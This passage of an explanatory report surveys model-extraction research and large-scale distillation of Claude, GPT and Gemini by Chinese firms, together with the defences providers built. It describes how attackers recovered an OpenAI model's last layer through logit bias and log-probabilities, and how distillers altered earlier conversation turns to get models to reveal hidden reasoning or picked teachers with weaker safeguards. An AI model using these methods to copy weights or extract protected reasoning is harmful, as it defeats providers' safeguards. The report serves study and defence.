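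They tested this on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.25 million parameters. Exhaustive search would have had to try 2²⁵⁶ sign combinations in each layer. The new methods found all the signs in about half an hour on a 256-core computer.

This attack was incomplete because the researchers started with every weight already known up to its sign. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) points out that they had not tested the step that recovers those unsigned weights and had assumed it would take relatively little time. That step turned out to be the main obstacle, and in practice nobody could get it to work beyond the third hidden layer.

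*Navigating the Deep* found two reasons for this. In deeper layers, the attacker often has too few independent equations and so computes the wrong weights. The attacker can also mistake bends from still deeper layers for bends in the layer under attack. Correcting both problems led to the first complete polynomial-time attack, on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons.

The larger of these networks had about 25,000 parameters, most of them in the first layer. The attack took about 19.5 hours on a desktop processor and more than 900 million queries, which would have cost about $93,000 at Amazon's price. It recovered 99.9% of the weights that could affect the output, but the copy was reliable on only 73% of the input space, where its relative error stayed below 0.04%. A few missing weights caused most of the errors, including one that affected the output for 23% of inputs. When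 the researchers doubled the width to 16 neurons, the attack got stuck at the seventh layer.

The search also used input values from -1,000 to 1,000. An image service could refuse most of these queries because brightness in a photograph is never negative.

### Recovering weights from labels alone

An attacker can find the same bends in confidence scores as in raw outputs, but not in labels. With labels alone, the attacker can still find points on the boundary between two labels by repeated halving, as with linear models. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces that meet at corners where a neuron switches, and the attacker can use these corners in place of the bends.

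*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the first attack of this kind that can in theory recover an equivalent network. The attack took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reports recovering nearly a million parameters from an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. According to *Navigating the Deep*, the fourth layer was unusually easy to recover because the network narrows sharply there.

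Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) pointed out in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that the label-only attack does not always run in polynomial time. A single neuron that is almost always on can block it, because the attack has to find inputs where the neuron switches on or off to measure its weights, and this becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. They suggested working out such a neuron's weights from its effect on later layers instead.

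Two papers from September 2026 go further. *Normal Alignment* gives a polynomial-time method for finding all the signs from labels. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* presents a complete label-only attack that uses an efficient method to find the signs.

### Smooth functions and transformers

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues thought they could relax most of their assumptions, but not the one about ReLU, because a smooth function has no bends to find. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) has since extended extraction to smooth functions such as GELU, which many language models use. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and *Beyond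 Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends it to recurrent networks, which process sequences. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers the case where the attacker doesn't know the architecture.

Language models are transformers, which consist of many similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which resembles the networks above. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that queries can recover attention weights in a simplified setting. In December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered a complete block with 1,049,088 parameters (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*).

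Their attack first measures the combined effect of all the attention heads, the parallel units in the attention part. It then recovers the feed-forward part, separates the heads, and adjusts all the weights together to fit the block's answers. It needed less than half a query per parameter, but each answer contained 256 numbers, so the attacker received at least 67 numbers per parameter. The 2020 attack on the digit classifier used about 30 numbers per parameter.

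The block had artificial weights, and the attacker could feed it any vectors and read its output directly. A customer of a language model can send only tokens from a fixed list, and the input passes through dozens of blocks before the answer comes back as text. Zheng and colleagues describe a concurrent attack by Lin and colleagues on transformers with several blocks, but the transformers were small, and the attack used 128-bit arithmetic and the final internal values for every token. The 2024 attack on OpenAI's production models recovered only their last layer.

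### What still protects large models

Low precision limits how exact a copy can be, but it doesn't always prevent one. Large models often use 16-bit formats, and the rounding wipes out the tiny differences that the 2020 attack measures. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) ruled out these attacks on its own image models because those models computed with 16-bit numbers and had widening layers. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem for their transformer block. For the smooth version of the feed-forward part, they trained a wider network on widely spaced answers and calculated the curvature from that network. The final copy's error was at most about 0.8% in the coarsest 16-bit format.

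A seller could also round the answers deliberately. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) notes that this can't be a general defence because some attacks need only labels. The paper mainly targets a defence from Kurian and Aysu's *Train to Defend* (2025), which changes the training so that neurons end up with similar weights. This makes it hard for an attacker to tell which measurements belong to which neuron. An attacker who knows about the defence can still recover the weights by grouping the measurements more carefully.

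Depth is harder to overcome because errors build up from layer to layer and each ReLU discards information. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) compared ReLU with leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, they recovered between 51 and 57 neurons with leaky ReLU and none with ReLU, even though the attack had access to the network's internal values.

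The number of queries is also an obstacle. At 30 per parameter, extracting a model with 100 billion parameters would take three trillion queries. A customer sending 5,000 requests a minute, the limit on the lowest listed tier for GPT-6 Astra, would need more than 1,100 years to send them.

These are all limits of current methods, and better methods may overcome them, but some limits are more fundamental. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) proves that an efficient algorithm can learn any network with one hidden layer if the answers are exact. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every deeper network. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) shows that a network with a modest, fixed number of layers can compute a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone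 without a secret key. No efficient attacker can learn to predict such a network, whatever queries they choose.

How hard a network is to copy also depends on how exact the copy must be. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (2022) proves that guaranteeing a small error on every input can take an infeasible number of queries, even when achieving a small average error is feasible. A network can have a narrow spike that almost every query misses, like the single secret application that a loan model might approve.

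Both results are about the hardest networks anyone could construct, so neither shows that a network produced by ordinary training, such as a bank's loan classifier, would be hard to copy.

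## Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's language models, 2024

The exact attacks on small networks start at the input and recover one layer at a time, which is infeasible for a model with dozens of large layers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, started at the output instead. For less than $20, they recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a transformation that no query can reveal. They believed they were the first to extract precise information about a deployed transformer.

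### Why the answers reveal the layer

A language model condenses the text it has read into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the results are the logits. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits.

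Suppose a tiny model has five tokens, A to E, and a hidden vector of two numbers. An attacker sends three prompts and sees these logits:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 |

The third row is the sum of the other two. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two rows, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The attacker can therefore find h by counting the linearly independent rows.

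To do the counting with real, rounded numbers, the attacker uses a singular value decomposition, which splits the table into independent patterns and gives each one a size, called its singular value. The sizes here are 17.3, 2.4 and 0, so h = 2. In a real model, rounding turns the zeros into small positive numbers, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop in size. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models, and their estimate of h was within one of the correct value for five. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768. When they looked inside the model, they found that it used only 757 directions at its normal precision.

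The same table gives the matrix. In every row, C = A + B, D = A − B and E = 2A + B, so the attacker can treat the logits of A and B as the two hidden numbers and write down a matrix that fits.

| Token | Attacker's matrix | Model's matrix |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| C | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| D | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| E | (2, 1) | (5, 3) |

The model's row is the first number in the attacker's row times (2, 1), plus the second number times (1, 1). Those four numbers make up the unknown transformation. For a real model, the transformation has h × h numbers, and the singular value decomposition produces the attacker's matrix directly.

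More queries don't help the attacker find the exact transformation. If the earlier layers mixed the hidden vector differently, a last layer altered to undo the mixing would still give the same answer to every query. Carlini and colleagues proved this for transformers. They also pointed out that providers often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, and that probably only one version of the matrix could be stored exactly in so few bits. Finding that version is NP-hard in general, but it might be feasible for particular models.

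### From five probabilities to every logit

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens, which is useful for encouraging or banning particular words.

Together, these two features let an attacker work out how far any token's logit was from that of the most likely token. A large enough bias pushes any token into the top five. Softmax shifts all the logits for a prompt by the same amount to produce log-probabilities, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. If the attacker adds 100 to an obscure token's logit and its log-probability comes out 92 higher than that of the token that is normally most likely, then its original logit is 8 lower than that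 token's.

Each query reveals the logits of four tokens this way, because one of the five places goes to the token that normally ranks first. With a vocabulary of 100,000, getting all the logits for one prompt takes 25,000 queries, and recovering the layer takes at least h prompts. Finding h alone takes fewer queries because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens per prompt.

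The obvious remedy was to stop customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. Without a bias, customers see log-probabilities for only the top few tokens. If they can set a bias but not see log-probabilities, they can still work out logits from which token the model outputs, but the best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Carlini and colleagues also suggested replacing the bias with a list of banned tokens, which would block their attack and keep one of the feature's main uses.

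### The models and what they cost

OpenAI gave permission for the attack on five models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
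| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, it also confirmed that the recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones once aligned by the best h × h transformation. The typical error was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix in the tests on open models. The researchers then deleted the data.

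*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently found the same weakness and did publish a hidden size for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers collected nearly 6,000 full answers for under $1,000, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They nevertheless guessed a hidden size of 4,096, because hidden sizes are usually powers of two and faulty answers can only increase the measured size. The guess is reasonable, but it requires about 500 corrupted answers that nobody has identified.

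OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to Carlini and colleagues, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the cost of the remaining methods to deter attacks. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reported that workarounds still gave access to log-probabilities on a handful of OpenAI models.

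### What a thief could do with the layer

The last layer is worth little by itself, because it turns hidden vectors into words and the thief doesn't have the network that produces those vectors. In Llama 3 70B, a larger open model, the last layer has about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. A rival that trained its own network would already have a last layer that fits it. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to recover the next layer.

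A competitor can learn something about the model's overall size from its hidden size. Most known transformers with a hidden size of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues inferred that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about that many for each token. It could have many more in total if it was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights at a time.

The layer is probably most useful as a shortcut to full answers. Once an attacker has collected h independent answers, about h logits from a new answer are enough to calculate the rest. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, this would reduce the calls needed for a full answer from 25,000 to about 800. Full answers make it easier to train a copy or reconstruct a hidden prompt, and one person could do the expensive first step and share the result.

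Honest customers could use the same measurements to detect changes made by their provider. If the logits for a prompt change but still fit the old last layer, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If they no longer fit, the last layer has changed.

### Low rank beyond the next token

The rank of a table is the number of independent rows it has. The last layer limits the rank of a table of next-token logits, but not the rank of a similar table for longer continuations, such as ten words. If that table also had low rank, an attacker might be able to copy the behaviour of the whole model.

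Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved that this works for one kind of low rank. They considered a table with a column for every possible beginning of a text and a row for every possible ending, where each entry is the probability of that ending given that beginning. Suppose a model is always in one of two hidden states, formal or casual, and may change state between words. The beginning then affects the probability of each ending only through the probability that the model is now in the formal state. Each column is therefore a mixture of the same two columns, so the rank is at most 2. This is a simple hidden Markov model, and any hidden Markov model with S hidden states has rank at most S.

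The attacker in this theorem chooses the beginning of a text and receives a random continuation, as often as they like, and needs no probabilities from the service. The algorithm looks for a small set of beginnings whose continuations can be mixed to imitate those of any other beginning, then learns how the mixture changes with each new token. Small errors could multiply at every token, so the algorithm limits them by solving an optimisation problem at each step. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and the accuracy required. Earlier work required an extra condition that many low-rank models don't meet.

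Nobody has shown that commercial language models have low rank in this sense. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar structure in open models, but in the logits instead of the probabilities. They joined up to 10,000 beginnings with as many continuations and recorded the logits of likely next tokens. A low-rank table approximated the results well, and its accuracy hardly changed as they enlarged the table. The pattern was absent in an untrained model but appeared early in training, and the last layer alone couldn't explain it.

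They then continued a prompt by mixing a model's answers to other prompts, including strings of scrambled words. The result was closer to the model's real output than the output of an earlier version of the same model was. But they had to query the model with the original prompt to work out the mixture.

A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any model whose logits are close enough to low rank. To be close enough for the proof, the approximation error must fall like a large power of 1/d as the rank d grows. On an open model with a billion parameters, the error fell roughly like 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes a rank about a thousand times higher. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on a very small model trained on children's stories, produced odd phrases, such as a bear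 who "soundly looked down the newspaper". The theorem is an advance in learning theory, but it doesn't yet threaten commercial models.

### Identifying a model from its answers

A model's logits can also identify it, because every model has its own last layer. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that a full set of logits from one version of a small open model fitted that version and none of the others they tried, including the versions saved just before and after it in training. This could expose a firm that secretly resells someone else's model. But anyone who extracts the last layer can forge logits that fit it.

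The 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues uses a stricter test. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length just before the last layer, placing it on a sphere. The last layer stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, and every genuine answer from the model lies on that ellipse. Someone who knows the ellipse can easily check an answer, but working out the ellipse from answers is hard. The queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the calculation alone would take thousands of years with the methods they tried.

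Even the order of the tokens, from most to least likely, can identify a model. The last layer in the five-token example can produce only 12 of the 120 possible orderings, ignoring ties. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, proved that constructing a last layer to fit a given set of orderings is NP-hard. As with the similar results on decision trees, a typical case could still be easy.

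They also found that a complete ordering of the tokens by probability leaks an approximate copy of the last layer, so hiding the probabilities themselves isn't enough to protect it. A provider could avoid this by publishing only the order of the top tokens. For a small open model with a hidden size of 512, the order of the top 370 tokens was enough to rule out a closely related model in half of the tests, while the leak became serious only at around 16,000 tokens.

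### What customers can see now

According to Liu, Evans and Xiong's *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude return no probabilities, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service returns the top five, and GPT-4 and Gemini return the top 20. In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, so the two accounts disagree about Gemini. Finlayson and colleagues presume that providers have cut back this access to prevent attacks like the one in 2024.

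| Method | Access it needs | Do current APIs give it? |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer extraction | A few log-probabilities plus token bias | Not for GPT-5 or Claude; only through workarounds on some OpenAI models in 2025 |
| Liu and Moitra's algorithm | Random continuations of any chosen beginning | Nearly, since a customer can send a prompt repeatedly and read the replies |
| Golowich and colleagues' algorithm | Every next-token logit after any chosen text | No |
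| Ellipse signature | Log-probabilities for at least h tokens | Not directly |
| Ranking signature | The order of the top few hundred tokens or more | No, the longest listed is 20 |

Liu and Moitra's method is the only one whose access requirements today's services nearly meet, but nobody has shown that commercial models are of the kind its guarantee covers. Someone who gets only text from a service can still train a model on it, without any guarantee of how close the copy will be.

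## Large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT and Gemini, 2024 to 2026

US developers and government agencies say that Chinese AI companies have been training models on answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini since at least late 2024, using false accounts to send many millions of queries. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes distillation as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". The leading developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, but the accusations concern distilling a competitor's model without permission.

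### What a student learns from text

The copyist sends prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. During training, the student reads a prompt and the start of the teacher's answer, then assigns a probability to each possible next token. The error is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The error falls from 1.61 when p is 0.2 to 0.22 when p is 0.8. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this error over all the saved answers, until the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

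Distillation doesn't use the teacher's weights, so the student can have a different size, different layers and different starting weights. The copyist usually wants accuracy and doesn't care much about fidelity, since a student that solves the same problems but words its answers differently is just as useful.

A student model learns little about solving hard problems from final answers alone. Suppose a borrower owes $10,000, is charged 1% interest for the month, and then pays $300. The remaining debt is $9,800, but the student can memorise that number without learning anything about loans. It can learn more from the working, in which interest adds $100, so only $200 of the payment reduces the debt. Current models write out working like this before they answer, often at great length, with false starts and checks. Researchers call it a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. A student trained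 on traces gets a correction at every step and can pick up habits, such as checking a result, that help with other problems.

Providers therefore hide their models' reasoning traces. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of extracting hidden traces from its API, and Google stopped showing Gemini's traces, probably because it feared distillation.

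Anthropic and OpenAI have both compared training a student model on full reasoning traces with training it on summaries. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while a student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. OpenAI compared two copies of one student. The copy trained on raw traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests than the one trained on summaries and final answers, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

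A stronger model can also grade a student model's work. In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The student can therefore be trained without any answers written by the grader. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, while Zhipu, another Chinese developer, used it to clean up reasoning traces before training. Over ten days in June 2026, 770,609 exchanges passed through Zhipu's cleaning step. Because campaigns use the teacher in different ways, the number of exchanges only roughly indicates how much of the teacher's text ended up in a student.

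### The accusations

Anthropic made the most detailed accusations, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The February report counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures in the September report add up to about 190 million.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
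|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions, grading and cleaning data |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
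| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, cleaning data, cybersecurity |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning |

The figures cover different periods, so Alibaba stands out more than it should. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, over half of Alibaba's average of 1.6 million.

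Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba prompted Claude to write out its reasoning and used the results to train Qwen 3.5 to 3.7. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another. Anthropic had already publicly accused Alibaba in June. That accusation covered activity from 22 April to 5 June, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

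Some companies got Claude's answers indirectly. SenseTime bought transcripts from intermediaries that had logged their customers' conversations. MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to Claude and GPT, and Anthropic believes it did this to collect exchanges. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly used Claude to answer some of their own customers and saved the results. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi also passed their users' private data to Claude, including names, email addresses and company documents.

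Anthropic linked the traffic to companies through internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata. It says some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it traced DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Most of this evidence is in Anthropic's private records, so outsiders largely have to trust its attributions.

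OpenAI and Google have published less. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026, describes an effort, begun in the first week of July, to extract protected reasoning. The operators manipulated conversations with the model until it reproduced the reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for this. Google's main example is a much smaller campaign of over 100,000 requests to Gemini, described in The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

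On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with other facts. It lists a dozen American models as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, before most of them existed. Claude 3.7 came out that February and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3. They also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model. But Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, a failed attempt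 by Zhipu.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations the next day. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Calling it neutral doesn't address the agencies' complaint, which was about false accounts and restricted models. The agencies had also called distillation legitimate. DeepSeek had responded to the accusation about R1 a year earlier, during peer review of its 2025 *Nature* paper. It said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though the web pages in its training data would have included some AI-written text.

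### How much the copies gained

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. They argue that the campaigns were too large and sophisticated to have been a mere supplement. But this is evidence of how much the companies collected and how hard they tried, not of how much their models improved. In February, Anthropic made the milder claim that these laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models.

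The advisory adds that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. This is a fair objection to treating the figure as the full price of a model, and DeepSeek's own technical report says the figure also excludes earlier research and experiments. But these omissions don't show how much of the model's ability came from Claude or GPT.

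The campaigns could have supplied more than enough material for the later stages of training, but not for all of it. DeepSeek says it fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. The 150,000 exchanges reported in February are less than a fifth of that number, while Alibaba's 151 million are nearly 190 times as many. For pretraining, the long first stage in which a model reads a huge amount of text, DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for V3. Even at 5,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's total would be only about 5% of that.

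A controlled comparison in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how valuable the later stages can be. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition, while another fine-tuned on R1's reasoning scored 72.6%. This was authorised distillation from DeepSeek's own model, but the benefit to a student doesn't depend on who owns the teacher. The researchers also thought that surpassing the teacher might still require better base models and more reinforcement learning. If so, distillation would help a company catch up much more than take the lead.

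Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But in much smaller independent tests, reported in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, students trained to imitate the teacher's answers directly were about as accurate with 10,000 queries as with 100, and those trained by two other methods became less accurate. The students had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to a large company using carefully chosen prompts. Still, it suggests that the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a copyist gained.

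The existing evidence supports the view that distillation helped substantially with reasoning and coding, but it doesn't establish that distillation was the core of anyone's strategy. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argued that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before committing to new restrictions. The new defences may help answer this. If they have cut off most of the supply of reasoning traces, companies that depended on those traces should start to fall behind.

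### Why safeguards do not carry over

Anthropic and OpenAI train Claude and GPT to refuse some requests, but they also use separate classifiers to check traffic, and their staff can ban accounts. A student model trained on ordinary answers from Claude or GPT doesn't inherit these external safeguards. It will learn to refuse only if its training data contain refusals, and a company that wants useful answers has little reason to keep refusals in the data.

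Removing dangerous subjects from the teacher's answers may not prevent a distilled student from helping with them. Anthropic found that a student could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject. This is plausible because a model that gets better at general reasoning can apply that skill to subjects the teacher never discussed.

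A company that distills another's model can add its own safeguards, so the danger isn't inherent to distillation. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic complains that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. When a company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can also try to train away the model's refusals.

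Zhipu's case shows that a teacher model's safeguards can at least limit what a student model learns. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because Fable's safeguards interfered. It then turned to another US company's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, Zhipu switched because its staff judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

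### Finding the accounts and the queries

Banning accounts one at a time doesn't work well. Anthropic described a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. According to the policy journal Just Security, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Anthropic now tries to trace a whole network to one organisation before acting, and can demand proof of identity from suspicious customers. By October it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. 新智元 reported in November that OpenAI also bans entire networks, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week.

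Both companies also look for distillation in the requests themselves. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations of it from hundreds of accounts suggest distillation. Anthropic has built a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning and, according to 许, wrongly flags less than 0.1% of innocent requests.

Even a low false-positive rate can affect many people. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a distiller, and the classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 from distillers and 999 from honest customers. The real proportions are unknown, but a provider that automatically bans people after one blocked request would run a considerable risk of banning honest customers. Evidence from many requests, or from the account itself, makes mistakes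 much less likely.

MMD and SEAT, two detectors in the October 2026 benchmark that analyse only queries, detected an attack that generates its own questions from templates and follow-ups. But like PRADA, they do poorly against attackers who ask ordinary questions.

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, proved that this weakness is partly unavoidable. The theorem covers defences that monitor queries and are meant to serve ordinary customers normally while stopping anyone who is copying the model. If learning parity with noise is hard enough, no efficient defence can do both for models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent. Learning parity with noise is the cryptographic problem of recovering a secret string of bits from equations about it, some of which are wrong.

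An attacker can use such a secret to disguise carefully chosen queries as random ones. The provider can't tell the difference without solving the hard problem, but the attacker knows the secret and can use the answers to rebuild the tree. The theorem doesn't cover language models. It also doesn't apply to a provider that also looks at who is asking, how they pay and where the requests come from, which is why account checks matter so much.

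### Hiding the reasoning, and what honest users pay

Claude's API returns reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Distillers found that they could get Claude to reveal this reasoning by changing earlier parts of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now guards against this by checking that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts.

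Together with the classifier and tighter limits for repeat offenders, this has cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract by 90% to 99%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic calls this "early evidence". It can count only the extraction it detects, and the figure measures how much data distillers got rather than how well their students perform. The student trained on summaries still solved 71.8% of the software tasks.

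Some of this protection also burdens honest developers. Many programs shorten old messages to save space or change the available tools halfway through a task, and these edits now cause errors on the affected models. Developers can have the affected blocks dropped instead, but Claude then loses its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens to make up for it. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard's error rate is below 0.1%, so honest customers pay even when a safeguard blocks their request by mistake.

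Anthropic says it has also given up a meaningful amount of revenue, on trillions of tokens, by refusing distillers' traffic. Distillers are paying customers, and 许 reports that Anthropic admits doing nothing would be easier. Anthropic warns that its efforts could fail if other providers don't build similar defences, because attackers will move to a less protected model, as Zhipu did.

### Answers that make bad training material

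A provider can also change the answers to make them less useful for training a student model. Antidistillation sampling changes how the model picks each token, favouring choices that should impair the student's training without ruining the answer. DOGe gets a similar effect by retraining the model's last layer, and Trace Rewriting rewrites the reasoning after the model has produced it.

The October benchmark tested all three among ten defences. Its six attacks range from simple imitation to methods that train the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. Each attack had 1,000 queries, and in the tests of defences the teacher was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

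| Kind of defence | Methods tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting suspicious queries | MMD, PRADA, SEAT | MMD and SEAT caught generated questions, but questions from a pool mostly passed |
| Making answers worse for training | Antidistillation sampling, DOGe, Trace Rewriting | Trace Rewriting had a modest but more consistent effect; the other two depended on the attack |
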